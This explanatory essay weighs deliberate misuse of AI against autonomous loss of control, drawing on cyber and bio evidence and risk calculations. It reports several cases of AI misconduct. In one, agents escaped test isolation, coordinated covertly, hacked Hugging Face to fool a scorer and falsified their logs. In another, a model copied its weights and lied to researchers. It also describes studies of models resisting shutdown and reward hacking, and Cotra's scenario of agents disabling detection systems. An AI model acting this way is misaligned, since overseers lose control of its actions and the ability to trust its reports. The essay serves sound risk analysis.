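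In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic skills, so inexperience is not a reliable safeguard. The trial by Hong and colleagues provides some support, since five beginners finished the core tasks in eight weeks without AI. But they had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials already in stock. A terrorist would have to find a laboratory and materials, then join the separate tasks into one process, without attracting attention.

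Because of these other obstacles, a given amount of help in the laboratory may translate into a smaller change in risk. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and practised forecasters what they would conclude if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The institute's paper, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, reports that they associated it with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A doubling would still be very bad, and this is an opinion about a hypothetical result, but it gives reason to doubt that a fivefold increase in skill means a fivefold increase in danger.

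### AI and hacking

Hackers have already used AI against real victims, so the evidence is not limited to trials. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September of that year and attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

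Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the campaign's tactical work. People chose the targets and built the system that directed the agents, then stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each intrusion. They decided when to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen logins, and which data to take. In one sequence, the AI worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage.

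PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* describes how security specialists soon doubted the 80-90% figure. Some caution is reasonable, because the figure measures how much of the work the AI did, not how difficult that work was. Choosing the victim and approving the break-in may matter more than hours of scanning. Anthropic also sells the product it was describing as powerful. But it volunteered that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up logins that didn't work, so the attackers had to check everything. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

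This case is also hard to use as evidence of uplift, because a state's hackers could already break into companies. The campaign showed that they could automate most of the work, and presumably attack more targets at once, but nobody knows how the same group would have done without AI.

By September 2026 there was better evidence. Anthropic had found the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Free software now gives anyone who downloads it much of what the Chinese group had to build for itself. Established groups gained too. One that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage had agents check whether security products could recognise its hacking tools, and rebuild any that were detected.

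#### Claude Mythos Preview

All of those attackers used Anthropic's less capable models. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release in the usual way. It said the model had found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A month later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that security professionals were calmer and that some thought the whole reaction overblown.

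In June Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It assessed finding a flaw in a program separately from writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in, though people often conflate the two. Epoch AI judged that Mythos was a real and large improvement at writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the existing trend. It could not tell how much Mythos had improved the finding of flaws in practice. Reports of new flaws had jumped, but Anthropic had also started a programme worth more than $100 million to secure important software, and spending that much extra money would uncover more flaws with almost any good model.

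Government tests also show AI getting better at cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In November 2025, the institute estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster rate, though the institute could not say whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

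AI clearly increases what hackers can do, but it is much less clear whether it increases their capacity for mass harm. In the known campaigns, hackers stole data and extorted money. Nobody has yet used AI-assisted hacking to kill people on the scale that Aum intended.

### AI as a tool without aims

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for helping develop modern AI, has long dismissed the idea that AI systems will try to take over. In a 2024 interview with *Time*, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he said it was a fallacy that "because a system is intelligent, it wants to take control". He added that this is not true even of people, since the cleverest are not usually the ones who want to rule. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador traced the urge to dominate to evolution. They wrote that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination,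 any more than horns do". On their account, a machine that did not evolve would have no such urge unless somebody built it in.

If that is right, any harm AI does should come from the people who design and use it. But LeCun does not conclude from this that malicious people will cause a catastrophe. He told *Time* that better AI systems would stop the badly behaved ones, much as the police and armies do now. He therefore supports only one premise of this argument, that AI has no lust for power, and rejects the claim that defences will fall behind.

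The obvious objection is that agents now take harmful steps that nobody ordered. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. That same month, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three occasions on which Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic was the second major AI company to disclose such an incident in July (Nolan, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, 2026).

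The two companies' cases are not equally good evidence. Anthropic had told its models to steal data from a made-up company, inside a test environment that was supposed to have no connection to the internet. SiliconANGLE reports that a configuration error had left the connection on. In the worst case, the made-up company shared its name with a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 hacked the organisation behind it. The model did roughly what Anthropic had told it to do, but to the wrong victim. The accident was serious, but it is consistent with the view that AI is a tool, since power tools can also injure bystanders.

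The Hugging Face break-in is harder to explain that way. Nobody had given OpenAI's models a company to attack, real or imaginary, and they picked one themselves. This doesn't refute LeCun, since cheating on a test doesn't show that a model wants to rule anyone. But the argument about malicious people also assumes that AI does harm only when a person intends it, and that is no longer true. A more modest version might survive, which is that AI systems sometimes do harm nobody ordered, but so far less than people have done with AI on purpose.

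### Whether defences keep pace

AI that finds flaws in software can help both attackers and defenders. In theory it should favour defenders, because software has a limited number of flaws and a system with none left would be impossible to break into. *Misuse Risks* objects that, in practice, many organisations struggle with even basic security, and an attacker needs only one weakness while the defender has to protect everything.

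A test came on October 21, 2026, when the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws in audits that used models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws faster than website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

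As of 26 October, nobody had reported the feared wave of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The flaws were usable, since attacks succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. Five days is a short time, and a careful intruder leaves little to report. Even so, this was about as favourable an opening as attackers could hope for, and the defenders seem to have got through it. They did so partly by taking the warning seriously, so the lack of disaster does not show that the fear was foolish.

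Open-weight models can shorten the time defenders have to prepare. Anthropic's plan for Mythos was to give selected organisations a head start, so that they could fix their software before criminals had anything as good. That head start lasts only until somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thought in June that it was already running out. He was discussing a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious people.

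If he is right, restricting the best models gives defenders a head start of months, and its value depends on how well they use it. Patching can be very quick for a browser that updates itself, but very slow for the machines in a hospital or a water plant. Attackers will have the abilities of today's best models long before the owners of those machines have installed the fixes that are available now.

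Attackers have a greater advantage in biology. *Misuse Risks* quotes an estimate that a new virus might cost about $100,000 to develop and a vaccine against it over $1 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, as one vaccine can protect billions of people, but people can't be vaccinated overnight the way software can be patched. Defences that act earlier, such as an AI model's refusal to help, are also inconsistent. Gounder writes that when Claude refused to help the group working on chikungunya, the group took its request to another AI model with weaker safeguards. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching such cases but pointed out that the effort was voluntary, as no American policy required it.

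The evidence that AI helps attackers is strong in hacking, but defenders also have AI and can repair the flaws it finds. In biology, defence is slow and expensive, but the evidence that AI gives people the ability to attack is still weak. The argument would be most worrying in a field where AI clearly helped attackers and defence was slow and expensive. Biology could become that field if better models turn correct advice into finished laboratory work.

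### How the risk grows with the number of people

Even if very few people would ever attempt a catastrophe, the risk might be large once enough people are able to. Suppose each capable person has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of attempting a catastrophe and succeeding. This number and the numbers of people below are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

The chance that a particular person does *not* succeed is then 0.9999. If the people act independently, the chance that none of them succeeds is 0.9999 multiplied by itself once for each person. The chance that at least one does is whatever remains:

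P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the yearly chance for each person and n is the number of capable people. For 1,000 people this gives about 10% a year, and for 10,000 people about 63%. Nobody has become any more malicious between the two cases. There are simply more people who could act on it.

The formula assumes independence, meaning that one person's success or failure is unrelated to anyone else's, which is doubtful here. If a newly published model gives good advice on weapons, everyone can get the same advice, and if a DNA supplier starts checking its orders properly, it hinders every would-be attacker at once. People also imitate each other, and governments react after a first attack. Aum's members shared one programme, so they should count as a single attempt.

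Suppose instead that attempts can succeed only when some shared weakness is open, which happens at random in one year out of ten. Each person's chance of success is 1 in 1,000 in those years and zero in the others, so the average chance per person is still 1 in 10,000.

| Capable people | Chance of at least one catastrophe a year, if people act independently | The same chance, if success depends on a shared weakness |
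|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 10% |

With a shared weakness, the yearly chance of any catastrophe never rises above 10%, however many people there are. But the average number of catastrophes is the same with or without the shared weakness, and for 10,000 people it is one a year. The shared weakness concentrates them, so on average nine years in ten are quiet and about ten attacks succeed in the other. A country that judged its safety by the quiet years would be badly prepared.

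Past experience also limits how high the invented number can be. *Misuse Risks* cites an estimate that in 2022 about 30,000 people had the skills to follow basic instructions for assembling a virus. If each of them had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would have been about three catastrophes a year on average. The probability of a year without one would have been 5%, and of four such years in a row about six in a million. Since nobody is known to have caused one, either the true chance per person is far lower or those skills are far from sufficient.

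Both are probably true, but most people with those skills in 2022 had spent years in training, among colleagues and supervisors who might have noticed something wrong, and had careers to lose. AI could give similar abilities to people without that training, oversight or career, who might be more likely to use them to cause harm. If 1,000 such people each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a year, again acting independently, the yearly risk would be 63%, the same as for 10,000 people at the original rate.

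## The argument that autonomous AI is the main danger

Every catastrophe in those calculations begins with a person who wants one. Other researchers worry more about catastrophes that nobody wants. These researchers include Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Their work fits together into an argument with five premises:

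1. Developers build AI systems that pursue goals with little supervision.
2. Training does not reliably give these systems the goals their developers intended.
3. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. AI systems may become able to act on those reasons.
5. A failure of this kind may be irreversible.

None of Bengio, Yampolskiy and Carlsmith puts the argument in exactly this form. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises their work. Bengio's version covers most of the argument, from the industry's move towards general-purpose agents to an irreversible loss of control. Yampolskiy examines how much control over AI is possible, and Carlsmith examines which systems could gain power over people and why they might do so.

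Autonomous AI would be the main danger if people could not reverse a loss of control. People can arrest a criminal and rebuild after an attack, but they might get no second attempt at controlling a system that had outmanoeuvred them. If they could regain control, someone could accept that AI systems will sometimes grab resources against people's wishes and still regard this as a nuisance, like computer viruses.

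### Goals and supervision

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control. Suppose a manager tells an agent to cut the firm's cloud-computing bill. Under explicit control, the agent follows the order literally and might delete everything the firm stores. Under implicit control, it applies common sense and leaves the customer database alone. Under intention-based control, it works out what the manager probably wants, perhaps a lower bill without a slower website. Under delegated control, it acts without waiting for an order, doing whatever it believes the manager would approve of.

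Yampolskiy argues that literal obedience is unsafe and that full delegation amounts to giving up control. Between these extremes, a system that interprets its orders is harder to predict but safer when the orders are badly worded, so even careful developers have a reason to give their systems some latitude. Dung, who co-wrote *Misalignment or misuse?*, adds that a collective action problem among developers makes it likely that somebody will build dangerous systems.

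Bengio himself raises the best objection, which is that nobody has to build agents. He has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals in the world. A hospital could ask it which drug was likely to work, and a doctor would still write the prescription. This may well be safer, but companies are building agents. An adviser is also fairly easy to turn into an agent, since somebody only has to write a program that carries out its advice. ARTEX, the hacking program that the FBI described, directs models in roughly this way.

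Training can go wrong even when developers score a model's work correctly. Suppose a company trains a customer service agent entirely on genuine complaints. The agent might learn to settle complaints fairly or to give everyone a refund. Both habits would score well in training, but the second would also give refunds to fraudsters. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It differs from reward hacking, in which the model exploits a flaw in the scoring, as OpenAI's model did when it copied the software it was supposed to recreate.

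Developers can reply that they find and correct such faults. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the surrounding computer systems during the same hacking exercises. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software it normally has in ChatGPT. But a company that starts tens of thousands of agents at once, as OpenAI did in July, needs a very low rate.

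Correction also works only on faults that people notice. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that a model might realize it was in training and "play the training game", behaving well to win trust and seizing power later. Nobody has shown a model carrying out such a plan from start to finish. Better evidence supports a more modest worry, that training has effects its designers don't foresee. Betley and colleagues trained models on a narrow task and found, to their surprise, that the models then misbehaved in many unrelated ways.

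### Resources and shutdown

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and continued operation help a system do whatever else it is trying to do.

A toy example shows why this might hold for most goals. Imagine that a system can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, there is a 9 in 10 chance that its favourite is one it can reach only by staying on. With n outcomes available to a system that stays on, the chance is

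n / (n + 1)

which gets closer to certainty the more the system is able to do. Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result in 2021. For agents that learn from rewards, most possible reward schemes make it optimal to gain power by keeping options open.

The example doesn't involve fear of death or a love of power, so the premise could be true even if LeCun is right that machines have no inborn urge to dominate. A better objection is that developers don't pick goals at random. They could train a system to rank stopping when asked above everything else, and it would then let people switch it off no matter how many other outcomes were available. They could also give it limited goals, since a system that only has to translate a contract by noon gains little from owning a bank account. Turner's proof also describes what an ideal agent would do, whereas real models pursue their goals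 imperfectly.

So developers could, at least in principle, design a system without these drives. But they would have to instil the restraint through training, which sometimes instils something else. The weight that the argument from instrumental convergence deserves therefore depends a good deal on how reliable training becomes.

### Ability and irreversibility

Carlsmith concentrates on systems with three features: advanced capabilities, the ability to make and carry out plans, and enough awareness of their situation to understand what they would gain from power over people. An AI system with all three might still fail to gain that power. It would need computers to run on, and most suitable ones are in data centres whose owners can turn them off. It would also face defenders with their own AI, which is why LeCun is optimistic. To succeed, it would probably have to be more capable than a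 good human hacker.

This is a strong objection to the claim that AI systems could soon overpower everyone, but the premise is only that they *may* become able to do so. A system would also need much less power if nobody noticed what it was doing.

People who doubt that an AI failure would be irreversible base their case largely on gradual development. If AI improves step by step, weak systems will misbehave before strong ones do, and developers can learn from the small failures. Aviation became safe in much this way, as investigators studied each crash and manufacturers changed the next aircraft. People who expect AI to follow this pattern predict a series of damaging but survivable incidents rather than a sudden takeover.

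Gradual development helps only if people can see the early failures and act on them. If Cotra's 2022 argument is right, developers would mostly catch the systems that were bad at hiding, and might assume the remaining ones were safe. Uuk and colleagues point out that research on making AI more capable receives vastly more money than research on making it safe, so people may be slow to learn from early failures. But no AI system has yet caused an irreversible loss of control. The belief that one might is a forecast based on reasoning about systems more capable than any observed so far.

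### Laboratory evidence up to mid-2025

Uuk and colleagues assessed the evidence that AI systems have the properties this argument relies on. They took eight properties from the literature and reviewed 19 studies that had tested for them. The systems in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so they are at least a year older than the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

The review judges each study by three kinds of validity. In a hypothetical experiment, a model lies to avoid shutdown. The experiment has construct validity if it measures deception, though the model might instead be acting out a familiar kind of story. It has content validity if it covers enough of the subject, since deception also includes hiding one's abilities. It has external validity if the model would do the same outside the laboratory.

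Three of the authors independently marked each kind of validity as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote. They rated a study's evidence "speculative" if it had even one "insufficient" mark. If most of the marks were "reasonable", they rated the property "highly plausible", or "highly implausible" if the study had found evidence against it. They rated all other cases "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". They then combined the studies for each property and worked out how stricter or more lenient marking would change the result.

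| Property | Studies | Rating | Strict marking | Lenient marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: planning and acting alone | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication: making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
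| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation: resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness: knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Some studies tested several properties, so the 19 studies produced 25 judgements. Twenty of these favoured the property tested, but no study received a "reasonable" mark for external validity, mainly because the experiments were artificial.

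The work on deception illustrates the difficulty. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, strongly instructed several models to pursue a goal and then gave them opportunities to cheat. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude 3 Opus copied what it took to be its own weights to another server, then lied about it to researchers posing as its developers. This behaviour is alarming, but the researchers had told the model to put its goal first.

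Other experiments have similar problems. Lynch and colleagues put 16 models into invented crises in which they faced shutdown, and some acted harmfully to prevent it. The scenarios left harmful action as the only way for a model to achieve its goal, so the models may have just been solving the problem they were given. Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. The models then rewrote the program that calculated their rewards in well under 1% of cases, though nobody had trained them to do so. Further training reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it.

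The two available studies of AI self-replication have conflicting results. Pan and colleagues found signs that models could copy themselves, while Black and colleagues tested the separate skills involved and found that models still fell short. Neither study showed a model persisting on its own for long in realistic conditions.

The overall verdict is that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence, not a probability. If a very good study proved that a model deceives its users once in a million conversations, deception would be highly plausible but very rare. Something that happens every day might be only weakly plausible if the evidence came from a poor study. Uuk and colleagues decline to calculate an overall probability from the eight ratings, because nobody has a tested account of how the properties combine or knows whether all of them together would be enough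 to cause loss of control.

The verdict could be too generous, since the review covers studies chosen partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones. It could also be too harsh, because a responsible researcher can't release a model onto the internet to see whether it spreads, so the evidence on the most dangerous abilities may never be very realistic. The review also leaves out passive loss of control, such as a finance ministry handing its budget over to AI.

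### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

OpenAI's agents then attacked a real company, with no human directing them. The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates advanced AI, and it worked with Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, reading messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

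On 8 July OpenAI began a new round of the ExploitGym hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they got around the test's isolation. Over the next five days, roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were copies of an internal research model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI has released, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

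Many of the agents had impossible exercises. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The company had also given some agents an unusually large amount of computing for reasoning, so they could keep trying long after a test with less computing would have ended.

METR found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first explained the attack as an attempt to get the answers, but within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any exercise without solving it. They had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got their answers. OpenAI's version of the test made no such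 check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed.

The agents also tried to fake the record of what they had done, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries. The falsifications METR found were small attempts and easy to spot, but better ones would have been harder to find. According to Greenblatt, the agents were trying to fool the scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

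#### Damage and delay

The damage was limited compared with what the same access might have allowed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into accounts at several other services and read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials, inside OpenAI. In July Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of changes to its public models. OpenAI said its customers' data were unaffected.

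OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission, but the people who led the response to a later security incident did not realise how significant this was. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call let the test continue. In early July the agents caused an outage in an internal OpenAI service. Engineers repaired it, and the tests resumed.

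The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, when Hugging Face cut the agents off. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its own data were affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a day after a new alert, and told the public on 21 July.

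So the early failures were visible, as people who expect gradual development would predict, but nobody acted on them effectively for almost two months. OpenAI already had a system that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. More hopefully, the company later estimated that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

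### A warning shot or a cheat

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It took the attack as evidence that, without proper safeguards, agents can get around technical controls, work together through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions without human direction. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that staff first treated the matter mainly as a security problem, but by September had come to see misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks as the cause.

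Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, thought the agent had found a way to cheat rather than gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* quotes other experts with similar views.

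Woodward was speaking on 22 July, five weeks before METR published its findings, and part of his view still holds up well. The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they hated anyone or wanted their freedom. But OpenAI had asked each of them to break into a particular piece of software through a particular flaw, not to attack another company, recruit each other or falsify their records.

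The agents' reasoning is also evidence that they were not simply following instructions. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway, partly to help their "peers". One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Some refused to take part. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how one agent proposed using compromised access to email a real person, then dropped the idea after a second agent vetoed it.

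Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, took a position between the two. He told Stokel-Walker that "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant the model had developed malicious goals. Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, told Scientific American that the case showed "the problem of misspecified goals". Both descriptions fit the later evidence better than Woodward's.

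In another sceptical reading, *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, Newport attributes the break-in to the unpredictability of language models rather than to a rogue intelligence. He notes that the creators of ExploitGym had often seen agents use a different flaw from the one they were given. This may be right, but it is not very reassuring. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as a developer's inability to reliably predict or steer a system, and an unpredictable model that hacks companies fits that definition.

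Some of the blame may belong to OpenAI rather than the AI. Stephen Casper, a public policy professor at Harvard, told Stokel-Walker that the test appeared to have been neither well isolated nor well monitored. OpenAI had also deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to see what they could do. The company therefore has some interest in presenting the episode as a warning to the whole world. Still, weak containment explains only how the agents got out, not why they tried to. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

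Cotra, who made the argument about the "training game" in 2022, was one of METR's investigators. She gave a much more alarming personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, she wrote, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She worries that a future group of agents could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, disable the systems that might detect it, and then bring in newer and more capable models as they arrived. If the company and later governments came to depend on those models, the agents might be able to seize power.

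The 50% figure is an impression, since nobody knows the total distance. Several steps in Cotra's account also require agents to hide from people for months, which these agents hardly tried to do. She acknowledges this, but warns that OpenAI might have learned much less if the agents had worked as hard at fooling investigators as they did at fooling the scorer, and that the next warning could be harder to see.

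### What the incident means for the five premises

The incident is good evidence that developers run AI systems with little supervision. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and left them working for days without its best monitoring. This was a test, not a product, but the same developers sell agents for long unsupervised jobs.

It is also good evidence that training does not reliably produce the intended goals. OpenAI's investigation found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that the training had then rewarded it. The company also traced the unauthorised messages to training. It had taught some agents to work in teams, and believes that others generalised the habit to situations where they were supposed to work alone. OpenAI intended neither behaviour. Developers may yet learn to prevent such behaviour, but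 OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI companies, had not done so by July 2026.

The evidence on resources and shutdown is split. Some agents stopped working on their own exercises and began collecting login details and access because these might be useful to the group, much as Bostrom's theory predicts. But the theory also predicts that agents will try to keep running, and METR saw the opposite. Agents volunteered for experiments that could wreck their own exercise or end their run, if the results would help the others cheat. Some agents recruited others that were nearly out of computing budget and pressed them to make the sacrifice. Arguably, the group was preserving its project, though not its members. Even so, the agents did not fight to keep OpenAI from ending the tests.

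The agents were more capable than the mid-2025 studies suggested. Situational awareness was the only property that Uuk and colleagues rated as implausible, yet these agents identified the test they were in, read the paper about it and planned around how they expected to be scored, although they got an important detail wrong. Together they did things that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability could not have done. But they duplicated each other's work, interfered with each other and never fooled the scorer in the period METR examined. When a large number of runs ended on 12 July, including those of the main coordinators, the attack on Hugging Face lost momentum.

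The incident does not support the premise that a loss of control is irreversible, since both companies regained control of their systems. There is no report that the agents copied themselves to computers outside OpenAI. Fortune notes that a model copying itself beyond its original system would be a bigger loss of control.

*…but have the weights left the server?*, a blog post about the incident, concedes that an escape is unlikely but argues that OpenAI should have to demonstrate that no copy of the weights got out, rather than ask the public to take this on trust. That demand is reasonable, because METR was not asked to establish how far the security breach went. METR also examined only the events up to 13 July, and the agents gained control of one of OpenAI's own computing clusters on 19 July. The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's own investigation to learn whether a copy escaped,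 which is the question that matters most for irreversibility.

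## Comparing the two dangers by likelihood, severity and timing

People who agree on all the evidence so far can still disagree about which danger is the main one, because "main" has several meanings. It can mean the danger that is more likely to cause a catastrophe, the one whose catastrophe would be worse, the one that will arrive sooner, or the one that people could reduce most with a given amount of effort.

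Misuse has clearly come first, since criminals and spies already use AI against victims, while no AI system is known to have permanently escaped human control. Severity is harder to judge. People who worry about autonomous AI usually say losing control would be worse because nobody could undo it, but a dictator whose police and censors were obedient AI systems might also be very hard to remove.

The more likely danger may be the less severe one. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack that kills a million people, and a 0.1% chance of an AI takeover that kills all eight billion. The attack is 100 times as likely, but multiplying each chance by the number of deaths gives an average of 100,000 deaths for the attack and 8 million for the takeover. This comparison is unreliable because nobody can measure the smaller probability. If the true chance of a takeover were 0.001%, its average would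 fall to 80,000 deaths and the attack would be the bigger worry.

Which danger should get priority also depends on how far spending would reduce each risk. Suppose a government could spend the same money on cutting one risk from 10% to 9.5%, or on cutting another, equally bad, from 2% to 1%. Spending it on the smaller risk would do twice as much good.

### Surviving misuse first

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, put forward a figure of 15% for the chance that humanity would lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and either go extinct or lose most of its future potential. AGI is roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work at least as well as people. The figure assumed that somebody would develop it by 2070.

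*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a forum post from that year, objects that this figure skips an earlier hurdle. AI improves step by step, and each new ability soon reaches everybody. The image generator DALL-E, for example, refused to make pornography or pictures of famous people, but users made both as soon as they had Stable Diffusion, a similar model that anyone could run. Long before AGI, then, some people will have very capable systems and will use them to do harm. Humanity will face the danger of losing control of AGI only if it survives this stage:

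chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe = chance of surviving misuse × 15%

The post concludes that the biggest existential risk is "humans deliberately using power stupidly, selfishly or both", and that people who fund AI safety should put more of their money into addressing that risk.

The formula is sound, but the 15% already includes some of the correction. That figure assumed that somebody had developed AGI, and a civilisation already destroyed by misuse would not develop it. The argument therefore lowers the overall chance that people will ever lose control of AGI, but gives no reason to think AGI would be easier to control once it existed.

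In the comments, the post's author put the overall chance "well below 5%". For misuse alone to bring it down that far, humanity's chance of surviving misuse would have to be below one in three. The author was also counting on two milder possibilities. Learning to prevent misuse might make AGI safer, and misuse might alarm governments into slowing AI research, as moratoriums slowed research on nuclear and biological weapons. Neither possibility makes misuse the larger catastrophe, and in the second, a survivable attack would protect people from losing control of AI later.

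One commenter pointed out that misuse can prevent a later loss of control in this way only if it is itself an existential catastrophe. The survivors of an attack that killed a million people could still build AGI. The author replied that somebody might tell every new model to become superintelligent and destroy humanity, and would presumably succeed somewhat before any model did so unprompted. The commenter thought the gap would be very short. This seems right, because a model that could destroy humanity on request would already have most of the abilities it needed to do so unprompted.

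#### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that misuse has a 1% chance of ending civilisation in every year from now on. Loss of control has no chance of doing so for the first five years, because AI is not yet capable enough, and a 3% chance in each year after that. Whichever happens first rules out the other. (If both would strike in the same year, count it as misuse.)

The chance of surviving the first five years is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, so misuse has a 4.9% chance of ending civilisation before loss of control is possible. From year six, both dangers reduce the remaining chance of survival.

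| Years from now | Misuse ends civilisation | Loss of control ends civilisation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0% | 95.1% |
| 10 | 9.3% | 13.0% | 77.7% |
| 20 | 15.8% | 32.4% | 51.8% |

Misuse is the only danger here for the first five years, but over ten years loss of control is the larger danger. Without misuse, the ten-year chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe would be 14.1%. The possibility that a misuse catastrophe happens first lowers that chance by only about one percentage point.

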